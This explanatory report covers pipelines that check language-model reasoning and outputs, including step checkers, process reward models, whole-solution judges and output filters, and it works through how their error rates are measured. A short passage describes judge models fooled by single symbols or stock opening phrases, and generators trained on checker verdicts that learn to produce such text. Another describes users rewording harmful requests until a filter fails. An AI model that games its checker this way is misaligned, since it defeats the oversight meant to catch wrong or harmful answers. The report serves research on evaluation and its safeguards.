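# Checking AI reasoning and outputs in stages: step verification, fact-checking and output filtering

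## What a checking pipeline does and how its mistakes are counted

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Much of its output is correct, but some contains arithmetic errors, dates with no basis, references to papers that do not exist or, less often, instructions that would help someone do harm. These passages read as fluently as the good ones, so developers place automatic checks between the model and the user. A checking pipeline consists of the model, the checks and the rules for what happens when text fails a check.

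The errors are common enough to matter. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering models from 2025, reports that 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 11.6% for gpt-5-main and 20.6% for the older GPT-4o.

In this report, the *generator* is the model whose reasoning and answers are being checked. A *checker* accepts or flags them, and can be another model, an ordinary program, or a person. Research papers also call a checker a verifier, judge or monitor.

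### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant, "If my parental leave starts on 2 March, when am I due back?" The system finds the staff handbook and passes it to the generator with the question. The generator first writes a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that many papers call a chain of thought: the handbook allows sixteen weeks, sixteen weeks is 112 days, and 112 days after 2 March is 22 June. Then it writes the two or three sentences that the employee will read.

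Checks can happen at several points. A step checker goes through the trace line by line and might catch a miscount of the days. It could be a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a trace, or a few lines of code, since this step is plain arithmetic. A claim checker splits the answer into atomic claims, which are single statements that it can test separately ("the leave lasts sixteen weeks"), and compares each with the handbook. An output filter is a classifier that checks the finished text for breaches of a safety policy, and it should find none here.

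The system then has to act on the verdicts. It can release the answer, or return it to the generator with a description of the problems and run the checks again on the revision. It can also withhold all or part of the answer and output "I don't know" instead, or pass the case to a person, in this example someone in the personnel office.

Working systems use different parts of this scheme. Aletheia, a mathematical research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think and described in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), repeatedly generates, verifies and corrects its output, using external tools. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested programs that look for invented references in scientific papers. They also built a cascade, in which a rule-based program marks every reference as verified, hallucinated or uncertain, and a language model with database access, which is more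 expensive to run, checks only the uncertain ones.

Passing any of these checks is weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which used one model to attack another's economic proofs, observes that when a checker fails to break a claim, this shows only that the attempts it made failed. If both models accept the same flawed lemma, the checker will miss the error.

### Catching mistakes and stopping harm

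A checking pipeline may be designed to catch the generator's mistakes, to stop harmful content, or to do both. A checker suited to one of these jobs can be a poor choice for the other.

Mistakes occur in some percentage of ordinary answers, while harmful requests are a very small share of a very large volume of traffic. The employee asking about leave wants the check to succeed, but someone seeking instructions for a weapon wants it to fail and will reword the request until it does. An average would be enough to measure arithmetic slips, but repeated attacks call for a stricter measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the company's flagship model, therefore reports a worst case, in which the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n* attempts allowed.

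This contrast weakens when developers use a checker's verdicts to train the generator, because the training rewards whatever the checker accepts, sound or not. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such training, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, to accept 80.6% of wrong answers on average, and Qwen2.5-72B to accept 66.8%. A generator can come to produce such text without anyone intending an attack.

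Wrong flags also vary in how much harm they do. A wrong flag on a calculation means only that the calculation has to be repeated. In a safety filter, it turns away somebody with a legitimate question, which is why OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers. Wrong flags can do harm when checking for mistakes, too. Kim and colleagues point out that flagging a reference accuses a named author. *AndroidFlux* (2026), which labeled the first error in recordings of phone-operating agents, deliberately let some errors go to keep wrong flags down, because a missed error only meant fewer examples, while a false label would have corrupted the starting point of every later experiment.

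### Four standards

An answer can be "right" in several senses. A checker can test for logical validity (a step follows from the steps before it), truth (a claim agrees with the facts), support (a given source backs the claim), or compliance with a policy. OpenAI's main safety metric, for example, is whether its own policies disallow the model's response or actions.

An output can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the handbook in the example is two years old and the company has since raised the leave to twenty weeks. The answer "22 June" follows from the handbook's figure, the handbook supports it, and no policy forbids it, but it is false because the employee is due back on 20 July. If the generator had picked up the new figure elsewhere and answered "20 July", the answer would be correct but would fail a check against the handbook. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions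 for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, makes the same point with a passage that names the previous holder of an office. The old name becomes the right answer if the user asks who held the office *according to the document*.

Conversely, a true sentence can misreport its source. In an example from the scoring scheme in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a document claims that 2+2=5, but the model's summary says that a study confirmed that 2+2=4. The scheme counts this as a failure because the reader gets a false belief about the document and no sign that the claim was changed. It has a separate category for summaries that report the claim unchanged and add a clearly marked note that it may be wrong. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) also has a separate label for sentences supported by outside knowledge but not by the document, so that they don't count as fabrications.

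Papers in this area use key terms inconsistently. "Hallucination" covers both false statements and unsupported ones. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with a summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected a vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it. That claim is both unsupported and false, so the example does little to separate the two. "Faithfulness" can also mean that the written reasoning represents the process that actually produced the answer, a meaning that the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) treats separately. Readers therefore need a paper's definition of the word to interpret its results.

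Even when the standard is settled, the measure may only approximate it. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of assistants for company documents, scores correctness and faithfulness separately, since a response can contain the expected answer and still add claims that the retrieved evidence does not support. Its faithfulness score compares responses with the retrieved evidence and with lists of expected and forbidden values, but does not assess the meaning of every statement. For Kim and colleagues, which checker ranked first depended on whether a real paper cited with the wrong conference counted as a hallucinated reference, a question on which publishers have not agreed.

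### Counting the errors

A *false accept* is a wrong or harmful item that the checker lets through. A *false reject* is a correct or harmless item that it flags. Most papers use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but they define them inconsistently. Kim and colleagues use "false positive" for a flag on a genuine reference, which is a false reject. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models, uses it for the acceptance of a wrong answer, which is a false accept.

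*Recall* is the share of wrong or harmful items that the checker flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are wrong or harmful. The *residual error rate* is the share of released outputs that are still wrong or harmful after all the checks.

In this example, a generator produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The checker flags 80 of the wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones, and the system withholds every flagged answer. The table compares this case with one that uses the same checker but a better generator, which produces only 10 wrong answers in 1,000.

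| | 100 wrong in 1,000 | 10 wrong in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Right answers flagged (false rejects) | 45 | about 50 |
| Precision | 80 of 125, or 64% | 8 of about 58, or 14% |
| Wrong answers released (false accepts) | 20 | 2 |
| Residual error rate | 20 of 875, or 2.3% | 2 of about 942, or 0.2% |

Recall is 80% in both columns, and in both the checker flags 5% of the right answers. Precision collapses anyway, because there are now many more right answers for every wrong one. Writing *p* for the share of answers that are wrong, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of right answers flagged:

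precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by *r*/*f*, here 0.80/0.05 = 16. Odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%, and odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, a probability of 14%.

The harm from these false alarms depends on what happens to the flagged answers. If the system generates them again, 50 unnecessary repeats in 1,000 add little computation. If a person reads each one, they will find nothing wrong about six times in seven. The right-hand column probably also overstates the checker's performance, since it assumes that recall stays at 80% as the generator improves. In *AndroidFlux*, weaker agents made cruder errors that were easier to detect, and a generator that errs once in a hundred answers has presumably stopped making the obvious ones.

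Kim and colleagues measured the effect on real checkers. Thirteen tools flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of genuine references. At a realistic rate of about 2% hallucinated references, the best tools were right about one in every 6 to 10 flags, and the tools that flagged the most were right about fewer than one in 35. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of about 16% at that rate. On the benchmark itself, where 54% of the entries are bad, the same model's error rates imply a precision of about 92%, but that figure is not useful to a conference planning to screen its submissions. High recall does not help much here. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the bad references, but in a batch of 1,000 with 20 bad ones, it would raise 18 correct flags and nearly 690 false ones.

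Rewording the prompt can also change a model's rate of false rejects, by 10 to 37 percentage points in Kim and colleagues' tests. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested models on finding errors in financial statements, and the rate on 43 clean statements ranged from 0 to 100% across model runs. In most of the false alarms, the models' arithmetic was right, but they mistook real discrepancies in simplified statements for accounting errors. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 planted errors and flagged none of the clean statements, so the task did not require a trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms.

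Residual error can mislead when quoted alone, since a checker lowers it by rejecting almost everything. *Checking the Checkers* cites a language-model checker that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, and a specialised scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Applied to the 1,000 answers with 100 wrong, those rates would leave residual errors of about 4.3% and 0.4%, at the price of discarding about 146 and 353 good answers. (The rates come from different test sets, so they show two ways of erring and do not rank the checkers.)

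Lu and colleagues measure the benefit to the whole system by *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share that the generator gets right unaided. They call the first share "precision", but the definition of precision above refers to flagged items, not accepted ones. In the left-hand column the gain is 97.7% minus 90%, or 7.7 points. Verifier gain predicts the improvement from letting the generator retry until the checker accepts an answer, and it tracked the measured improvement well when Lu and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts.

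All of these rates also depend on the unit counted and on the sample. In OpenAI's chart, the o3 model has an error rate of 12.7% by claim, while 22.0% of its responses contain a major error. The hallucination test in the Astra system card uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and OpenAI warns that its rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. Whether either kind of figure can replace the 10% or 1% in the table depends on what the pipeline will receive.

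### Whether checking is easier than producing

Most checking rests on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples where the assumption holds and where it fails. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

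*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a formal reason for the variation. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can check a candidate by comparing the two, so checking cannot be much harder than answering. As the number of correct answers grows, producing one of them gets easier, but the checker must still be able to judge any candidate. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but confirming that a given large number is the product of exactly two primes may require factoring it.

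Measurements on language models roughly follow this pattern. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more on sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on questions of specialist or everyday knowledge, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. Except on a few problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had got right. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the models did better than a checker that approves every step, since such a checker would be correct on exactly the steps that were right.

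For facts, the advantage depends on how often the training data covered them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. After the researchers changed the facts, the models produced the new answer when asked for one, but confirmed both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. A checker in that state, relying on memory, would approve both the previous and the current holder of an office.

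Preparation can make a task easier to check. Wei notes that an answer key makes any competition problem trivial to mark, and that good test cases do much the same for code, although someone has to write them. For the leave question, the answer key is the current handbook. A checker that has it needs no other information about the company, but a checker with only the old edition will keep approving 22 June.

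## Checking the individual steps of a reasoning chain

An answer key checks only the final answer, not the steps that lead to it. A model can reach the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, by guessing, or by stating a familiar answer that does not follow from its derivation. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and reports 12. The answer is correct, but the model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16. The same method may well fail on the next problem, and in ordinary use there is no answer key to reveal the error.

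### Right answers from wrong steps

Advani estimated how common this is in three models small enough to run on consumer hardware: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The models answered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). They wrote 10,734 traces in numbered steps, some with plain instructions and some with extra help, such as a reference text. Three commercial models then marked each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and the majority mark was used. Advani classed a trace as flawed if its average mark was below 0.8.

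Of the traces that reached the right answer, 50% of Mistral's, 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's were flawed. The rate was highest on HotpotQA, at 68% on average and 84% for Qwen. Qwen is relatively strong for its size, and Advani suggests that its longer chains gave it more chances to make mistakes.

These figures depend heavily on the judges and the cut-off. The three judges agreed well on a sample of 500 steps (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.657, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they may share a mistaken idea of what a good step looks like. The cut-off is also stricter for short traces than for long ones. Two half-marks in a four-step trace bring the average down to 0.75, so the trace counts as flawed, while a ten-step trace with one fatal error averages 0.9 and passes.

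*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate for a much stronger generator. Wu and colleagues studied 674,000 mathematics solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, taken from a public training set whose compilers had checked only the final answers. They ran a trained step checker eight times on each solution and counted the solution as suspect if the checker reported an error at least six times. This flagged 53,700 solutions, or 8%. Human experts reviewed 50 of these and confirmed errors in 44, which puts the share of all solutions with real errors at about 7%, or more if the six-vote rule missed some. Nineteen of the 50 altered the problem or assumed a condition it did not contain. Wu and colleagues tolerated minor logical gaps, so their standard was looser than Advani's. Neither rate can be applied to a different generator, but both are high enough that a correct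 final answer is poor evidence of a sound derivation.

### How a process reward model learns to score steps

A process reward model usually gives each step a score between 0 and 1. In the standard design, the score depends only on the question, the earlier steps and the step itself, so the model can score a trace while the generator is still writing it.

A reasoning trace has to be divided into steps before a checker can judge them individually. Advani told the generators to number their steps. Many systems split the trace at line breaks, which works badly when one generator starts a new line for every operation and another puts a whole argument in one paragraph. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, had a language model insert the breaks and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process. Step length affects what a checker can find, since a long step can hide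 one error among several correct operations, and a very short one may lack the context needed to judge it.

The model also needs training examples with a label on each step. These labels first came from people. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human judgements on steps in mathematics solutions. Its labels stop at the first wrong step of each solution. Researchers have since used it to train and test many checkers. Human labels are expensive, particularly for long traces, so Wu and colleagues had the current version of their checker judge each solution several times and mainly sent experts the solutions on which its verdicts differed. After several rounds of labelling and retraining, they had more than 40,000 annotated solutions.

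Rollouts avoid human labelling altogether. The generator starts from a given step and completes the solution *K* times, and a program compares the final answers with the known correct one. The estimated value of step *i* is

*vᵢ* = (number of continuations from step *i* that reach the right answer) / *K*

This estimate is noisy. If the true chance of success from a step is *v*, the standard error with *K* continuations is √(*v*(1 − *v*)/*K*). With eight continuations and an even chance of success, the standard error is about 0.18, so two equally good steps can easily receive values of 0.375 and 0.75. Some schemes reduce the value to a yes or no, labeling a step wrong only if every continuation fails. If the problem is hard and the generator succeeds from a sound step one time in five, all eight continuations will fail about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), and the sound step will be labeled "wrong".

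More continuations reduce this noise but do not remove the bias, because the method measures the chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the step is valid. A wrong step will get a high value if the generator often corrects the error later or guesses the right answer.

A stronger model can also label the steps directly. This is cheap, but Wu and colleagues point out that the labelling model's ability then limits the checker. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem by having a large model plant errors at chosen places in mathematics solutions, so they knew in advance where each error began. But planted errors may not resemble the ones that generators make on their own.

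### Turning step scores into one score

To accept or reject a solution, or choose between several, a pipeline must combine the step scores into one number for the whole trace. The two usual rules are to multiply the scores or to take the lowest. These rules can rank solutions differently, as in this example with two four-step solutions to the same problem.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Minimum |
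|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Solution B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

A, which has one doubtful step and three nearly certain ones, scores higher by the product, but B scores higher by the minimum because none of its steps is as weak as A's last.

If each score is the probability that a step is right, given that all the earlier steps are right, then the product of the scores is the probability that the whole trace is right. This is a good reason to use the product when the scores can be interpreted that way, but it penalises length. Steps that each score 0.95 give a product of 0.81 over four steps and 0.49 over fourteen, so a careful solution that spells everything out can score lower than a terse one. Using the minimum score avoids this penalty, but it ignores all the other steps, and a single mistaken low score will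 give a good solution a low overall score.

Multiplying step scores works badly when the scores are learned from rollouts. Each score already estimates the chance that the trace will end correctly, so the product counts the same doubt several times. Advani's average is a third rule, and it penalizes a single fatal step the least of the three.

Choosing between solutions by step scores has brought modest gains. Zhang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, write eight solutions to each problem in six mathematics sets. A single attempt was right 41.0% of the time, and taking the most frequent of the eight answers raised this to 48.0%. Five of the seven earlier step scorers they tested did worse than that. The best of the seven reached 49.6%, and Zhang and colleagues' own larger scorer reached 51.0%. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 61.4% of the problems, so the scorers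 missed most of the possible improvement.

### Critics that look for the first wrong step

The main alternative to a trained scorer is a critic, a general language model prompted to return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. The task stops at the first error because a later step may correctly apply a wrong intermediate result, which makes it unclear whether that step should count as correct.

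A critic needs no special training, can work in any subject and can explain its verdict, but it has to generate text for every trace, whereas many trained scorers produce a score without writing anything. The two designs have become more similar. The checkers from Wu and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues are both trained models that write an analysis before giving a verdict. Even the smaller of Zhang and colleagues' two models, with four billion parameters, used about 19,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 18 seconds per problem.

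Advani trained a tiny classifier that needs little compute, taking 5 to 10 milliseconds per trace. It reproduced the judges' "flawed" label with 88% precision and 87% recall. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the text and seven features such as the number of steps. It cannot check the logic of an argument, so it has presumably learned patterns common in flawed traces from these three models.

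### Two benchmarks in mathematics

The standard test of whether a checker can find the first error is ProcessBench. As the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes it, the benchmark has 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition and olympiad problems, in which people have marked the earliest wrong step or confirmed that there is none. Its score combines two rates: the share *a* of faulty solutions in which the checker names exactly the right step, and the share *b* of correct solutions that it passes. The result is their harmonic mean:

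F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions a checker passes and the share of errors it locates. It stays close to the lower of the two rates and is zero for a checker that approves everything. *GPRM* reports that on the hardest part of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-72B passed 96.3% of the correct solutions but located only 19.0% of the errors, for an F1 of 31.7.

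In *ProcessBench* (2024), trained scorers typically did worse than prompted critics and struggled with harder problems. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, rivalled GPT-4o as a critic but trailed o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The early scorers' labels may explain some of their weakness. Math-Shepherd-7B, trained on labels from rollouts, scored 31.5, while a Qwen scorer of similar size trained on human labels from PRM800K scored 56.5, though the two also had different base models.

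Scores have since risen, but it is harder to tell what they measure. Zhang and colleagues report 75.8 for their best model and 87.9 for o1-mini in the same table. Sun and colleagues measured 84.4 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 80.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both with extended thinking. GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be worse at mathematics than o1-mini, a small model from 2024. *ProcessBench* warns that some of its labels may be wrong, especially on olympiad problems, which would lower the score of a checker that is right. Testing methods also differ, so a five-point difference between two papers means very little. For the scorer Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, Sun and colleagues report 78.3, while Wu and colleagues, who calculate F1 differently, report about 73.

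Noticing that a solution contains an error is much easier than locating it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 80.3 on ProcessBench when it had to name the exact step, and 94.2 when any flag on a faulty solution counted as correct. The lower score is relevant if the system will repair the reasoning from the faulty step, and the higher one if it will only reject the answer.

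*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can judge every step of a solution. The team took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain particular kinds of error, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a theorem from the wrong field. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps in nine categories, one of which consists of correct alternative solutions. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged over 92% of the changes to be sound. The score is based on F1 for the wrong steps, adjusted for some models' tendency to favour one verdict.

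In the original PRMBench tests, the best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, scored 68.8, against 83.8 for people. Zhang and colleagues have since reported 74.6 for their larger model. They also reported 70.3 for the same Gemini model, which is another sign that scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Part of the remaining gap between models and people comes from redundant and circular steps, which PRMBench counts as faults, although Song and colleagues acknowledge that a redundant step does not make a solution incorrect. On the four categories that deal with false or inconsistent statements, Zhang and colleagues' model averages 77.6 and people average 84.3. This is probably the fairer comparison for a pipeline where only the correctness of the answer matters.

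### Weaker detection outside mathematics

Most step checkers were trained on mathematics, and most of the tests are mathematical too. Earlier exceptions listed in *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, include BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers logical reasoning, and MR-Ben, which extends to medicine, biology and code. The broadest recent evidence comes from LSR-Ben (GR-Ben in an earlier version), which contains 3,595 solutions from 15 language models, in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution, and all three agreed on 76% of the solutions that Sun and colleagues kept. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of the original solutions, many of them because no two annotators agreed, so the benchmark probably lacks some of the hardest cases.

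Sun and colleagues tested 22 models and ran the same ones on ProcessBench. The scores are F1, calculated as above.

| Checker | ProcessBench (mathematics) | LSR-Ben (science and logic) |
|---|---|---|
| Universal-PRM-7B, trained scorer | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained scorer | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM, trained scorer with data beyond mathematics | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5, critic | 72.7 | 50.1 |
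| GPT-5.5, critic with extended thinking | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, critic with extended thinking | 84.4 | 64.4 |

Every checker does worse outside mathematics, but the trained scorers' results drop much more. Universal-PRM-7B beats GPT-5.5 (without extended thinking) on mathematics but gets little more than half its score elsewhere. Broader training data does help, since VersaPRM, with eight billion parameters, scores nearly as high as a mathematical scorer nine times its size. Extended thinking improves most critics, although several do no better or worse on analogies.

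The two types of checker also make different mistakes. Sun and colleagues examined how the four best models of each type handled solutions that contained an error. On average, the trained scorers missed the first wrong step in 53% of these solutions and flagged an earlier, correct step in 23%. The general models did so in 27% and 29%, respectively. The scorers therefore located about 25% of the errors correctly, and the general models about 45%. Of the eight models, GPT-5.5 was the most likely to flag a step as wrong. It missed only 18% of the errors but flagged a correct step too early in 42% of the solutions.

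The scorers were weakest on errors of knowledge, such as a false statement about chemistry, and missed 67% of them. This fits their training on mathematics problems, which seldom depend on outside facts. For the general models, Sun and colleagues name arithmetic as the weak point, with 36% of errors missed on average, but the rate varied widely between models. Kimi-K2 missed 55% of arithmetic errors and GPT-5.5 missed 43%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 missed only 19%, a smaller share than it missed of knowledge errors. These tests ran with extended thinking switched off, so the models had little room to redo the calculations. A few lines of code can catch many such errors with less computation, as a later section describes.

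Results are no better for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in a series of actions. Zhang and colleagues' larger model found the earliest mistake in 54% of recorded agent runs, and the best method built on GPT-4.1 found it in 45%.

### Where an error shows and where it began

A checker that works forward through a trace stops at the first step it cannot accept. That step may be where the trouble becomes visible, several steps after it started. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, illustrate this with a medical trace about a ten-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes. Step 2 commits to a cause that the evidence does not yet support. Steps 3 and 4 give accurate background on the immune system. Step 5 then refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a diuretic drug and beta cells produce insulin. A forward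 checker blamed step 5, but the annotated first error is step 2. (It is not obvious how the premature claim in step 2 would lead to the wrong word in step 5, so the case shows a misplaced flag more clearly than it shows an error spreading.)

The distinction matters most for repair. If the system regenerates the trace from step 5, it keeps the faulty premise.

Wang and colleagues check every step in both directions. A step has incoming support if it follows from the question and the steps already accepted, and outgoing support if it is a valid basis for the next step. Forward checking can detect only a lack of incoming support, but their method also stops at a step that seems justified by what came before and does not support what comes after. It then breaks that part of the trace into smaller pieces and checks again, because the step may only have been too coarse. If the problem persists,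 a language model proposes up to five steps where the error might have begun. The system rewrites each candidate, tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency, and uses the results to choose the most likely origin.

The method helps more on longer chains. On an arithmetic task of adjustable depth, with Llama-3.3-70B as the checking model, it scored slightly below a forward checker at the shallowest setting (98.4 against 99.4) but well above it at the deepest (56.5 against 46.6). On ProcessBench's school problems, which have short solutions, it gained little or nothing with two of the four models tested.

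On medical traces, much of the improvement was offset by more false flags on correct reasoning. With Qwen2.5-32B, the method located 40% of the planted errors, compared with 28% for the forward checker, but the share of correct traces it passed fell from 82% to 71%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it flagged slightly more than half of the correct traces.

### Traces that go wrong and then recover

Reasoning models often try an approach, abandon it when it fails and start again. A checker that reads the steps in order will flag the abandoned attempt as the first error, even if nothing in the final argument depends on it. A pipeline that rejects such traces penalizes the generator for correcting its own mistakes.

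Wu and colleagues use a language model to condense the long trace into a short, linear solution that keeps only the steps leading to the answer. The checker then looks for the first wrong step in that solution. The shorter text takes less work to check, and it made it practical for experts to label tens of thousands of solutions. On 2,200 held-out solutions, the checker scored 83.1, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. These scores give credit for flagging any step in a faulty solution. When the models had to identify the exact step, they scored 74.7 and 67.3 respectively. The checker located errors less well than Qwen3-Max-Preview on ProcessBench, so its advantage is limited to the longer, harder material it was built for.

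Condensing the reasoning can also make checking less reliable. Two of the six mistaken flags in the experts' sample of 50 occurred because the summary left a logical gap that the checker mistook for an error in the reasoning. A summariser may also omit or correct a faulty step, and the checker will then approve an argument that the generator never made.

Zhang and colleagues leave the detours in the trace. When their checker judges a step, it sees the rest of the trace, including the later steps, and its own verdicts on the earlier steps. Without the later steps, the checker located the first error in 49% of cases, chose the wrong step in 38% and missed the error in 13%. With the later steps, it chose the wrong step in 16%. Removing the later steps from the finished system lowered its ProcessBench score from 72.3 to 56.3.

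They attribute the improvement largely to corrected detours. Wu and colleagues note that the solutions in ProcessBench come from models that do not produce long exploratory traces, so corrected detours may be only part of the explanation. Some of the gain could equally come from later steps exposing an earlier mistake, the effect that Wang and colleagues exploit.

A checker that uses later steps to judge a step has to wait until those steps are written. In finished traces, the later steps already exist, and including them added only about 10% to token use. When the checker instead guides generation by choosing the best of eight candidate next steps, the system must first complete all eight solutions. This raised token use by 72%, and average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 55.0%.

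### How strict to make a step checker

A trained scorer needs a cut-off score below which a step counts as wrong. Raising the cut-off catches more errors but also flags more correct steps. For each subject, Sun and colleagues chose the cut-off with the highest F1 on 40 solutions, half of them faulty. A sample this small sets the cut-off only roughly, since a single solution shifts the rate of caught errors or of false flags by five percentage points. If a critic judges a trace several times, the number of flags required to reject it can be adjusted in a similar way. Wu and colleagues required six flags out of eight, which gives fewer false rejects than acting on a single flag.

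A checker needs a very low rate of false rejects per step to be usable on long traces. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 25% of correct traces with fourteen steps, roughly the average length in LSR-Ben. At 5% per step, it will flag about half of them.

Changing a critic's underlying model can alter its strictness as much as changing the cut-off. In Wang and colleagues' medical test, critics judged the complete trace in a single pass. Qwen2.5-32B passed 98.7% of the correct traces and located 17.8% of the errors, while DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 33.3% and located 44.9%. These rates give F1 scores of about 30 and 38, so DeepSeek ranks higher on the benchmark. But in a batch of 1,000 traces with 100 faulty ones, DeepSeek would wrongly flag about 600 of the 900 correct traces, and Qwen about 12. F1 gives the two rates equal weight, whatever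 the mix of good and bad traces. A pipeline that receives mostly correct reasoning therefore needs a cut-off chosen on a sample with a similar share of errors.

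## Judging whole solutions and asking a model to check its own work

Some faults do not belong to any single step. A proof can omit a case, or prove that A implies B when the problem asked for the reverse, even though every line follows from the one before. To catch these faults, a checker has to read the whole solution and compare it with the question. The model that generated the solution can do this, which takes little extra compute and needs no second model, but its judgments of its own work have particular weaknesses.

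### How a model judges a complete solution

The judge is usually a general language model. It receives a prompt containing instructions, the problem and the solution, then writes an explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed form that a program can read, such as "correct" or "incorrect". Some prompts add a rubric listing what earns or loses marks. The judge may then give a score out of seven, for example, and the system rejects anything below seven.

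Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same judge can accept a solution on one run and reject it on the next. Researchers measure this by repeating the call. If a judge accepts a particular proof with probability *q*, the chance that three independent runs all agree is

*q*³ + (1 − *q*)³

If a judge accepts a solution with probability *q* on each run, the chance that three independent runs all agree is *q*³ + (1 − *q*)³, which is 73% when *q* is 0.9 and only 25% when *q* is 0.5. The share of solutions on which all runs agree is the judge's self-consistency rate. A low rate means that a single verdict depends partly on chance, but a high rate is not evidence of accuracy, since a judge that rejects every solution has a rate of 100%.

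### Six models on olympiad proofs

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania measured the accuracy and self-consistency of language models as judges of proofs. They tested two of the strongest models then available, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at low and high reasoning effort, and four smaller open models (GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion). The proofs, written by language models for olympiad-level problems and graded by human experts, came from IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench. Where the grades ran from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct. The judges saw no reference solution or problem-specific marking scheme, and a checker in service usually has neither.

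The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs that a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%, however many proofs are flawed. The models' scores, averaged over three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort.

That gap of about 11 points understates how much more often the small models accept flawed proofs. Their rate of false accepts (Naik and colleagues' "false negatives") was on average 13.3 points higher than the large models', while their rates of false rejects ("false positives") differed by only 1.1 points. Balanced accuracy averages the two rates, so it roughly halves the difference in false accepts.

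The small models were also less consistent, by up to about 25 points over three runs. Even the least consistent of the large models beat the best of the small ones by about 7.6 points. Higher reasoning effort made all the models more consistent.

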